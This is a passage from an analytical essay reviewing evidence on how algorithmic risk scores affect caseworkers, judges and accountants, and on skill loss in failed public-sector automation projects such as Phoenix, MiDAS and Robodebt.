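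The discussion notes give some idea of how this happened. Grimon and Mills used a language model to sort the notes into 131 topics, then tried to predict from the topics whether a team had seen a score. They did slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Teams that saw a score mentioned siblings or custody more often (by 4.1 percentage points, p = 0.059) and used more words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (by 4.3 points, p = 0.039). Their discussions were no shorter. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

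Grimon and Mills think that the score spared workers from adding up a long history, so they could concentrate on what had since changed in the family. If that is right, the software did a clerical task and the team deliberated better as a result. But word counts are a crude measure of reasoning. A team might write "prior" more often only because it was explaining why the score was high, and the notes do not record how team members responded to objections.

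### What the score would have done alone

Grimon and Mills also estimated whether the county would have done better by using the score alone to choose which children to investigate. The law did not allow them to try this, so they took the families whose teams had seen no score and compared the teams' decisions with a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Scores and decisions were almost unrelated in this group, so 100 children would divide roughly as follows.

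| | Team investigated | Team did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate | 9 | 21 |
| Rule would not investigate | 21 | 49 |

The rule's choice matches the team's for 58 of the children, and hospital records already show what happened to them. For the 21 whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assume that they would have been no worse off without an investigation, an assumption that favours the rule. For the 21 whom only the rule would have selected, they subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm each child suffered, stopping at zero hospital visits. They then repeat the calculation with larger and smaller benefits.

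The teams that saw the score did better than this generous version of the rule as long as the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, although the difference was within the margin of error. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference between children in foster care and other children in the trial. The rule could match the teams only if the benefit were large, because few children could gain from it. The 21 extra children would have to gain about 0.24 each on average to match the teams' improvement of 0.05, and more than half of all the children in the trial had no later hospital visit to prevent.

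These estimates do not prove that people using a score do better than the score alone, because the difference could be due to chance. But even on assumptions that favour automation, Grimon and Mills found no sign that replacing the teams would have helped. They also estimated that following the rule would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than the teams' decisions did.

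In a separate calculation, they asked whether the county should have required teams to investigate the children with the highest scores. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, and only 0.1 above when it had. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped teams without the tool, but teams with it were already finding most of the children in danger.

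The result depends on the workers having information that the tool lacked. They had read the allegation, which the agency had deliberately left out of the calculation, partly to remind them that their own judgment mattered. A current language model could read both the allegation and the history. Staff would then have less information of their own to add, and might no longer improve on the system's advice.

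### How teams treat a score they disagree with

Unlike word counts, transcripts can show how people argue. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and a random subset went to teams that could see the score. These teams discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score. On average, teams spent 12 minutes on a referral, including less than three on their initial deliberation.

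When the score matched the team's view, members said so and went on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question a matching score. Teams had to decide whether to investigate, and they ignored scores in the middle of the range because these did not support either choice. One worker said "I don't know what that means" about a score of 12.

When a score contradicted team members, they looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old reports, was too sensitive to a parent's drinking, or could not take account of a recent divorce or of help the family was already getting. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems. Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision, both times from taking no further action to having someone look into the case.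 In one, an allegation of physical abuse with a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, an allegation of sexual abuse with a score of 20, a worker no longer felt comfortable leaving the family alone.

The teams examined only the scores they disliked, which is different from automation bias. If a team's first impression and the score are wrong in the same direction, this habit will catch neither mistake. Some of the teams' reasons for disagreeing with the score were good, since the tool did ignore the new report. Others were mistaken because workers did not know enough about the tool. Several assumed that it counted parents' criminal records, which it did not. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some workers admitted that they had not read the materials.

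The score improved decisions in Larimer County but hardly affected them in Douglas County. The order of events may explain part of the difference. Teams in Larimer County saw the score before their discussion, so it could influence what they talked about, while teams in Douglas County saw it after they had made up their minds. Eiermann and colleagues also looked for decisions that changed, and this method would miss any effect the score had on discussion before a team reached a decision. Nobody has tested whether the order matters by randomly varying it within one county. If it does, designers face a trade-off, because showing a score late protects independent judgment but also makes useful information easier to dismiss.

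The Douglas County recordings belong to a larger randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the time per referral by about 5%, and found that staff relied on it less when they had better information from other sources. On a 12-minute referral, 5% is 36 seconds. Teams lost no deliberation if they saved all of that time while looking up the family's history, but they lost about a fifth of their initial deliberation if all of the savings came from there.

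Eiermann and colleagues add that teams with the score in this larger trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more likely to close low-risk ones. Workers may fear missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit. The trial cannot show whether children were better off because, as Grimon and Mills explain, the pandemic disrupted it and the tool was assigned by team and day, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups.

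### Where the score had more influence, and where its influence faded

In a newer trial, officials' decisions moved closer to a risk score when they were shown it. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the researchers randomly gave them a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, little changed for the other children, and reports of further maltreatment fell.

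These supervisors clearly used the score, but they may still have been reasoning, since a good supervisor should sometimes change her mind when she learns something new about a child. The results may differ from Colorado's because a supervisor has no colleagues present to argue against the score, or because she makes a different decision at a later stage. Experience could matter too, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that junior screeners' decisions followed a risk score more closely than those of senior screeners.

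In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied how a risk score affected officials' decisions in a large western county. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, they estimate that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to send more of the remaining cases to a milder form of assessment. These effects were small and weakened after the first few months, whereas they should have grown if officials were slowly becoming dependent on the score.

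The study was not a randomised trial. Once the tool was in use, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same, so the meetings probably differed in other ways. Haim and Vaithianathan do not know which earlier referrals went to morning meetings, so they cannot check whether the gap existed before the tool. Vaithianathan also led the development of tools of this type, but a developer would have little reason to look for evidence that their influence fades. The result is evidence against staff deferring more to the tool over time, at least over the first two years, but it does not show whether they could still judge a case as well as before.

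### Deliberating in a group

Working in a group can help people keep thinking for themselves because they have to give their reasons out loud. In both Douglas County cases where the decision changed, one member voiced a doubt and the others had to answer it. A caseworker alone at her desk might have felt the same doubt and signed anyway. Larimer County requires everyone to agree, which makes a doubter even harder to ignore. The members there also look up different records, so each may know something the others do not.

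None of these trials compared groups with individuals, so the benefit of deliberating together is still an inference. Grimon and Mills could compare only larger teams with smaller ones. The score seemed to reduce some group disparities more when larger teams used it, but Grimon and Mills found no detectable difference in how much it reduced harm overall. The county also had not assigned team sizes at random. Groups can also strengthen a shared mistake. In Douglas County, team members often gave one another reasons to dismiss the score.

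Group discussion takes little staff time if it is limited to the most difficult cases. Five people who talk for 12 minutes use an hour of staff time. In the benefits office, discussing all 2,000 weekly claims this way would take half of the 4,000 working hours, while discussing the 100 most difficult would take 2.5%. The office could not rely entirely on the system's own output to identify those 100 claims, because the group would then never see the mistakes the system made with the most confidence.

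A group also can't deliberate well if its members no longer care enough to object. In *Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?*, Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a new algorithm makes staff cynical about change or tired of it. They ran a randomised trial in a Danish unemployment insurance fund that introduced a tool to support the counselling of people who had just lost their jobs. They found no evidence that the tool had either effect. In further analysis, they found signs that the effects might depend on how long someone had worked there, so the overall result could conceal harm to some employees. The finding is mildly reassuring about morale, but staff can become worse at their work without losing enthusiasm for it.

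### Why these trials cannot detect slow loss

Nearly everyone in these trials had learned the job before the tool arrived, and researchers observed them for only months. In Larimer County, the same workers continued to decide about half the cases without a score. Even if the cases with a score gave them no practice, the simple model of forgetting, with a loss of 20% a year, would predict that their skill fell by only about 14% by the end of the trial. The true loss was probably much smaller, because the teams still read and discussed every referral.

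A longer trial of the same kind would not solve the problem, because when the same staff handle cases with and without the score, any general loss of skill affects both groups and comparing them does not reveal it. Suppose a team at first recognises 60 of 100 dangerous cases without the score and 70 with it, and years later 45 without it and 58 with it. The measured benefit of the score has risen from 10 cases to 13, but the team now recognises fewer cases with the score (58) than it first did without it (60).

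Grimon and Mills checked for some changes over time. The benefit was similar across the first three quarters of the sample but disappeared in the last quarter, probably because they had too little time to follow those children. At the end, supervisors still knew that the score summarised only a family's history, which suggests that they had not come to rely on it for everything. Grimon and Mills accept that these checks are limited and call for longer studies of how such tools affect workers' competence and who stays in the job. They suspect that working with an algorithm might teach people to make better decisions, but their study did not test whether it does this or the opposite.

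To detect a slow loss of deliberative capacity, researchers would have to randomly assign the tool to workers or whole offices instead of to families. Some staff, including new recruits, would use the score for every case for several years, while others would never see it. Both groups would then judge the same set of past referrals without the score.

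## Records of agencies and courts that use algorithms

Unlike the trials, agencies' records can cover years, and they include people hired after the software arrived. Some of the most useful records come from the child abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving its call screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family, to help them decide which reports to investigate.

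In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners with 16 junior ones across 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. The seniors had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards, while the juniors had started work after it arrived. Among reports with similar allegations and families, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.78 percentage points if a senior handled the report and by 1.09 if a junior did. The chance of an investigation therefore rose by about 15 percentage points from the lowest score to the highest for seniors, and by about 21 for juniors. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the comparison includes only 27 screeners.

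Juniors may never have learned to judge a report without the score, as Mill's argument would predict. Or they may have used the score better than seniors did. The score contains information about risk, and seniors may have neglected it out of habit. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were in danger, so they could not tell whose decisions were better.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. The senior screeners in the data are those who stayed after the tool arrived, and people who trust their own judgment may be more likely to stay in such a job. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave experienced screeners complex cases, for which a score based on old records may be less helpful.

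Another 49 people worked at the hotline temporarily, and their decisions followed the score about as closely as the seniors' did. If people relied on the score because they had too little practice working without it, the temporary staff should have resembled the juniors, unless many of them had learned the work before 2016. New screeners may also have relied more than experienced ones on a family's recorded history long before any software summarised it. Researchers could check this by calculating scores for older reports, but Cheng and Chouldechova used only data from after the tool's introduction.

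### When the hotline displayed wrong scores

A fault in the county's software provided a better test of independent judgment. Until February 2019, the program that fetched a family's records often returned zero instead of the actual count, which made many families' scores too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in a separate system.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each family should have had. They then compared reports that displayed correct scores with reports that displayed similar but incorrect ones. If screeners simply followed the displayed score, they would investigate the same share of each group.

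Staff did not rely only on the displayed scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed and around 30% of the others. They also seem to have picked the right families, since after an investigation the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, but to only 15% of the others in that range.

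Scores that were too high are harder to assess. The software flagged a report if the estimated risk of foster care was 18 or higher, and screeners then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they resisted some of the mistaken flags.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis under the same main title, gives reason for caution. It included only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance. It also compared these reports with similar ones that had no flag. A mistaken flag seemed to multiply the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01), and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The two results are compatible,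 because staff may follow a wrong flag less often than a right one and still investigate more than they would have with no flag. The comparison with unflagged reports is the better test of automation bias, and it suggests there may have been some.

The scores that were too low mostly belonged to families with longer records, because a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history. Some reports about these families may have sounded serious enough on the telephone for staff to investigate whatever the score. The studies are therefore good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but they cannot show how many wrong scores anyone noticed.

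The fault lasted two and a half years, and the screeners who compensated for it never knew it existed. Staff can correct individual decisions without discovering that the system is broken. In the benefits office, a caseworker who finds the hospital letter saves one man's payment, but someone still has to notice that the software loses every letter from that hospital. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but might instead have trusted those data and stopped checking the original records.

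They also asked whether people who had never worked without the tool would cope as well, since most of the staff they studied had learned to read the raw records first. Cheng and Chouldechova were able to answer this for the period up to July 2018. Among reports without a flag, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by 14 percentage points for senior staff and 15 for junior staff, compared with the same score when it was correct. The junior staff were evidently using information other than the score, which counts against the idea that they had no judgment of their own.

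The result is less clear for flagged reports with scores that were too high. Among these, seniors' reports led to an investigation about five percentage points less often than when the score was correct, while juniors' reports showed no such drop, but the groups are too small to establish a real difference. The juniors also worked alongside seniors who could teach them, so these records cannot show how an office would perform once nobody there remembered working without a score.

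### Influence that faded

An algorithm's influence in Virginia's courts seems to have shrunk, although it should have grown if judges were becoming more dependent on it. From July 2002, judges across the state received a risk assessment for many people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. A box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to jail or prison for anyone whose score fell below a cutoff.

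Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise similar defendants just below and just above the risk-score cutoff for a recommendation against jail or prison. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the defendants who received it avoided jail or prison. Judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

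Some of the judges' departures came from disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool fully, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the departures were systematic enough to suggest that judges had other objectives. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust. Most of these convictions came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors probably influenced the pattern too.

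In child protection, Haim and Vaithianathan saw a similar gap narrow between morning meetings with a score and afternoon meetings without one, even though teams seemed to consult the score more over time. Teams may have read the score and ignored it. Or they may have learned from it which families tend to be at low risk and applied that in the afternoon too, in which case the gap closed because the tool had changed decisions in both meetings. Haim and Vaithianathan doubt that staff saw enough scores to learn this much, but they list it as a possible explanation. A narrowing gap therefore does not rule out growing dependence on the tool.

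### Employment services

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to recommend job-search help or training for the people most likely to stay unemployed. Caseworkers can depart from the recommendation. In 2022 the booking system assigned caseworkers to jobseekers more or less at random. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer 2025) uses this assignment to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm's recommendation.

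If help goes to the people who need it most, those left to search alone should be the ones who would find work anyway, so a high employment rate among them is a sign of good targeting. Rambjer estimates that caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered this rate by 1.3 percentage points, and that only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The departures also reduced overall employment, so they worsened results on both of the service's aims, helping the neediest and getting more people into work.

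Poor forecasting does not fully explain this. Caseworkers had to record a reason for certain departures, and when they wrote that someone had good prospects of finding a job, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer suspects they were also pursuing aims of their own. For example, they gave more places to people born in Sweden than the algorithm recommended, which reduced its tendency to favour immigrants. Employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while employment among immigrants did not change.

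Sometimes an algorithm changes what officials do without anyone overriding it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers. After the first meeting with each jobseeker, caseworkers recorded how long they expected the person to be unemployed. They then saw a computer's forecast for a random half of the jobseekers. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

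Caseworkers revised their expectations, but they put more effort into people forecast to find work quickly. They were more likely to call these people back for a second meeting within a month, and these people left unemployment sooner. Without a forecast, caseworkers did not favour people likely to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner think caseworkers wanted to avoid blame, since a supervisor may conclude that a caseworker did too little when someone takes longer to find work than the computer predicted. The tool gave forecasts but no recommendations, so a count of overrides would have missed the whole effect.

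From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor. The low rate alone does not prove that human oversight failed, though critics often cite it as proof.

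### What an override rate can measure

A low override rate is as ambiguous as a low count of AI incidents in Niu's data. The table gives invented figures for four benefits offices, each with 2,000 claims a week. In this example, every claim has one right answer, so overriding a correct output produces a wrong decision.

| Invented office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Wrong outputs that staff caught | Override rate | Share of wrong outputs caught | Wrong decisions after review |
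|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, alert staff | 20 | 20 | 16 | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| Poor system, passive staff | 200 | 20 | 16 | 1% | 8% | 188 |
| Poor system, alert staff | 200 | 200 | 160 | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Good system, staff who override at random | 20 | 200 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 216 |

The excellent office and the passive one both have an override rate of 1%, so an inspector who saw only the rates could not tell them apart. A higher rate would not be reassuring either. Staff in the last office override ten times as often as staff in the first, and their overrides raise the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 216. In the Swedish results, caseworkers who departed from the algorithm also made things worse on average, but to a lesser degree.

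Override rates also depend on how much effort an override takes. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case. Virginia judges could ignore a recommendation for leniency without explaining why in writing, by giving the ordinary guideline sentence. Even if both groups had equal skill and equally good tools, the judges would probably depart from the advice more often.

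The share of wrong outputs that staff catch is a much better measure of contestation skill, but someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. Successful appeals don't identify them all, because many people with a wrong refusal never appeal, and people who wrongly receive money have no reason to. The office could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the output. If the system is good, the sample has to be large, because at an error rate of 1%, 200 claims will contain only about two errors.

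This measure can also fall when nobody has lost any skill. Suppose 150 of the 200 errors in the third office are obvious and staff catch them all, while the other 50 are subtle and staff catch ten. If an update then removes the obvious errors, staff still catch ten of the remaining 50, but their score drops from 80% to 20%. To track skill over time, the office would have to test staff on errors of the same difficulty each year.

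Even then, the number would leave out part of what contestation involves. The Virginia judges who spared young defendants were not correcting a wrong prediction. The child protection transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues studied contain staff's arguments against a score, which a count of overrides cannot capture. To find out whether its staff can still argue a case, an office has to read some of their reasons.

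### Which records begin before the tool

Only some of these studies have the baseline that a claim of capacity loss needs.

| Study | Baseline from before the tool |
|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues and Fogliato and colleagues, Allegheny County | Yes, decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 |
| Cheng and Chouldechova, Allegheny County | None |
| Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia | Yes, earlier sentences, with ineligible defendants as a comparison group |
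| Haim and Vaithianathan, western US county | Partial, because the earlier records do not reliably separate morning from afternoon meetings |
| Rambjer, Sweden | None, since the comparison is with the algorithm's own recommendations |
| Arni and Körtner, Fribourg | Each caseworker's own forecast, recorded before the computer's |

In their abstract, Haim and Vaithianathan describe comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool was introduced, but they concede in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made the comparison impossible.

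Allegheny's baseline is more useful because researchers could calculate the scores that reports from before the tool would have received. Staff investigated about 45% of reports before and after the tool arrived, but the share investigated among reports with the highest risk of foster care rose from 58% to 71%. This establishes that the tool changed which families the county investigated. Because staff saw a score for more than 90% of reports by 2017, the data do not show what they could have done without the tool that year.

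None of these baselines measures unaided skill both before a tool arrived and after years of using it. Fribourg's method could come close with little extra effort, because caseworkers had to commit to a forecast before they saw the computer's. An agency that collected such forecasts in every case and compared them with outcomes would learn each year how good its staff's own judgment was. Caseworkers might make careless forecasts once they knew that a better one was about to appear on the screen. The agency could check for this by withholding the computer's forecast in a random share of cases, as Fribourg did, and telling caseworkers in advance which cases those were.

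## Organisations that could no longer do the work themselves

Occasionally an organisation stops using a system it has relied on for years, and its staff have to do the work themselves again. An accounting firm in northern Europe did this in 2015, and researchers began interviewing its staff the following year. The firm is the best-documented case of an organisation losing a skill through disuse. Inquiries, auditors and courts have examined much larger failures with automated systems at public agencies, but most of those failures had other causes.

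### An accounting firm without its software

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies that own many buildings, vehicles and machines. Its accountants have to record how much value these assets lose each year, known as depreciation. In the firm's country, tax law and accounting rules treat depreciation differently, so the same machine can have two values. If nobody tracks the difference, it builds up over the years and becomes hard to trace. The rules change often and the tax agency gives little practical guidance, so people learn the work mainly by doing it.

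Until 2008 the firm's accountants did much of the fixed-asset accounting by hand. Then the firm bought specialised software (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*). Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the software did the rest, including producing a report laid out like the official tax form. It worked so well that the tax agency hardly ever had questions. After seven years, managers replaced it with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT systems. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

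Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the firm's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. The old software had always recorded them automatically, and one accountant said they had not known it needed to be done. The firm had to call in consultants from the supplier whose product it had just dropped, and they worked out the missing figures.

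Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found all this by accident. They went to the firm in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they were now struggling with fixed assets. By 2020 the researchers had held 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 from the firm, two from the software supplier and one from the national association of accounting firms.

They conclude that the accountants had become inattentive to their work in three ways. The accountants no longer followed what the software was doing, although it could display the logic behind its figures. They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already took care of the rules. They also stopped checking the results, and submitted tax reports unexamined even though they were legally responsible for them. When the tax agency asked a question,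 one accountant copied the answer the software suggested.

The software's explanations may have encouraged this. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants relied on the software more readily because they knew they could look up an explanation. If so, a law that requires agencies to make explanations available to staff may do little for contestation skill unless staff have a reason to read them.

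### Why the safeguard failed

The firm's managers had foreseen some of the risk. They made one accountant the "key user" of the software, whose job was to attend outside courses and teach colleagues about rule changes. But they only encouraged the other accountants to take outside training, and never tested what anyone knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its main expert just when the other accountants needed one. A small group can preserve a skill for an organisation, but this firm relied on one person, whose role was tied to the software.

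Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with feedback loops. Accountants can lighten the burden of fixed-asset work by practising until it becomes easy, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. Those who rely on the software become complacent and pay less attention, so their skill falls. The work would then be harder for them to do themselves, so they want the software even more. Managers get caught in a similar loop. The software improves the firm's results, so they see no reason to insist on training, and skill falls further.

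Erskine and Davis similarly predict that government institutions will gradually abandon their checks on a system that is usually right. The accounting firm is evidence that this can happen, at least in a private company. Unlike Sahoo's equation, the model allows for recovery, because practice makes the work easier and so encourages more practice.

The firm did recover. Its accountants asked for the old automation back, but managers refused because they felt the staff should have the skill themselves. The accountants studied tax law, asked colleagues in other departments for help and used old client files to work out how the software had calculated its figures. Managers made training compulsory, and the staff solved example cases together and wrote manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

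Military surgeons took six months to regain their earlier performance after a deployment. The accountants took longer, perhaps because few of their colleagues remembered the work, whereas the surgeons returned to hospitals where colleagues had kept operating.

The study has weaknesses as evidence of capacity loss. Nobody tested the accountants before 2008, so the baseline depends on what people remembered years later. The dates are also uncertain. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, states that the firm had used the software for over a decade. Only four of the employees interviewed had lost skill, and two of those had joined around the time the software arrived. These two knew the standard cases but had never fully learned the difficult ones, so their problem was partly missed learning,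 as it was for the students and programmers in the experiments. The firm still lost capacity, because its staff could do the work in 2008 but not in 2015.

Poor planning could also explain the mismatched balance sheets. Managers did not realise how much the old software did, so they assigned nobody to the missing step. Skilled accountants might have overlooked it too in the confusion of a new system. But poor planning would not explain why the staff still found the work so hard once they knew what was missing. The researchers also showed their model to other professional accountants, who found it fitted their experience. That makes the loops plausible but does not establish that they caused the decline.

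### Canada's pay system

The Canadian government also lost much of its ability to process pay by hand, but mainly because it removed the people who did it. Federal departments used to employ about 2,000 pay advisors, who processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. By early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 advisors' posts in those departments and replaced them with 460 advisors and 90 support staff. It expected new software, called Phoenix, to automate enough of the work for the remaining advisors to handle the rest.

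The pay advisors in Miramichi were already falling behind before the Phoenix pay system went live in February 2016. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that before pay work moved to Miramichi, each advisor handled pay for an average of 184 employees. The government expected each advisor to handle 200 after the move and 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015 officials knew that the Miramichi advisors could manage only about 150 each. The auditors blamed this largely on a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisors had not moved to Miramichi and many of the new ones had never done the job.

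Inexperience accounts for only about 14% of the shortfall, though, and the other 86% or so came from having too few advisors. At 150 employees each, the 460 advisors could serve 69,000 of the 184,000 people whose pay the centre was taking over, which left 115,000 without an advisor. If they had been as productive as advisors in the old departments, they could have served about 84,600, which would still have left 99,400 without one.

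Phoenix was supposed to close that gap but could not. To stay within budget, the executives in charge had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay. They cancelled the only pilot because the software had serious defects and they had no time to reschedule it. They also went ahead without considering a consultants' report that recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel.

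Outstanding pay requests at the centre rose from about 95,600 just before Phoenix launched to 494,500 in June 2017. In the auditors' sample, the share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later. The department in charge took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better. At first it thought that staff elsewhere were entering data late or incorrectly. Phoenix relied on about 200 custom-built programs, and by the end of June 2017 the department had analysed six of them.

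PIPSC (2026), a union of public-sector professionals, argues that the expertise needed to fix Phoenix had left with the 1,200 advisors. The union has an interest in more permanent jobs, but the auditors' findings on inexperience support part of its argument. A good test would compare the 46 departments that lost their advisors with the 55 that kept theirs (about 800 advisors), because all of them used Phoenix. If the 55 had coped well, the job cuts would be the likely cause of the other departments' problems. The auditors could not compare outstanding requests because nobody had yet gathered the figures for the 55.

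The limited evidence suggests that experienced staff would have helped but could not have prevented the failure. The auditors examined two departments that had kept their advisors, and both had significant difficulty giving Phoenix accurate information on time. Some departments found ways round the problem. Correctional Service Canada adapted its own system for shift workers to send data to Phoenix, and Statistics Canada kept using its old pay system for temporary census staff. The Government of Canada's *Final advisory report* on the replacement project cites independent reviews that traced the problems to business processes more than to technology. For example, Phoenix needed details of new employees on the day they started work, but departments sent them eight to ten days later on average.

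Ten years after the launch, people still do most of the work that the government wanted to automate. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), the pay centre processed 104,000 transactions in the month to 25 March 2026, 79,000 of them by hand. Another 206,000 were waiting, including 92,000 that were more than a year old. But the backlog had fallen by 412,000 since January 2018, and the department says pay accuracy was 98.4% by the end of 2025.

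PIPSC calculates that the government has spent nearly C$5 billion on Phoenix's failures since 2017. The original plan was to save C$70 million a year, so recovering that money would take about 70 years of the planned savings. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2 billion for replacing Phoenix, but this estimate excludes important costs of moving departments to the new system.

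The government was already in a weak position in the early 2000s, when, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada, the old pay system was failing and many departments had high turnover among their advisors. Delegation still contributed to the later loss of capacity, because the government cut advisors' posts on the assumption that software would do their work.

### Denmark's debt collectors and Michigan's fraud investigators

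Denmark's tax authority also reduced its staff before its software worked. In 2005 the authority took over the collection of public debts from local councils, whose employees had pursued unpaid bills themselves. It cut collection staff because it expected a system called EFI to automate most of this work. EFI arrived years late, in 2013. In 2015 government lawyers found that EFI was collecting some debts unlawfully, including debts too old to enforce, and the tax minister shut it down.

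The authority had no working system and not enough people to do the work without one. Staff also had to work out which of a huge number of old debts were still valid, and a replacement system took several more years. Experienced collectors could have recovered some of the money by hand, but they could not easily have repaired records that were already unreliable. As in Canada, the government had counted on savings from a system before anyone knew whether it worked.

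Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Employees had previously investigated suspicious claims and decided whether they were fraudulent, but MiDAS could do this without them. It compared records, sent the claimant a questionnaire and could find fraud if no satisfactory answer arrived in time. The agency reportedly shed about a third of its staff around the same time. Claimants and their lawyers exposed the system's errors, often after the state had begun taking money from people's wages or tax refunds, and the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015.

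The state then reviewed its decisions, finishing in 2017. It reversed about 85% of roughly 40,000 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of about 22,600 in which an employee played some part. It repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

The 44% error rate is alarming because it means employees often made or approved false accusations, but it does not prove that they had lost skill. Nobody has published a comparable error rate from before 2013, and the employees may have been short of time or seen only the evidence that MiDAS selected. The lower error rate in their cases also does not prove that they caught many mistakes, because those cases may have differed from the rest.

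### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the most notorious failure of automation in a welfare system, yet the evidence suggests that many of the people who worked on it still knew how to recognise a bad decision. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the scheme describes the earlier method in an overview reprinted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with tax records and selected the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer then reviewed each file by hand.

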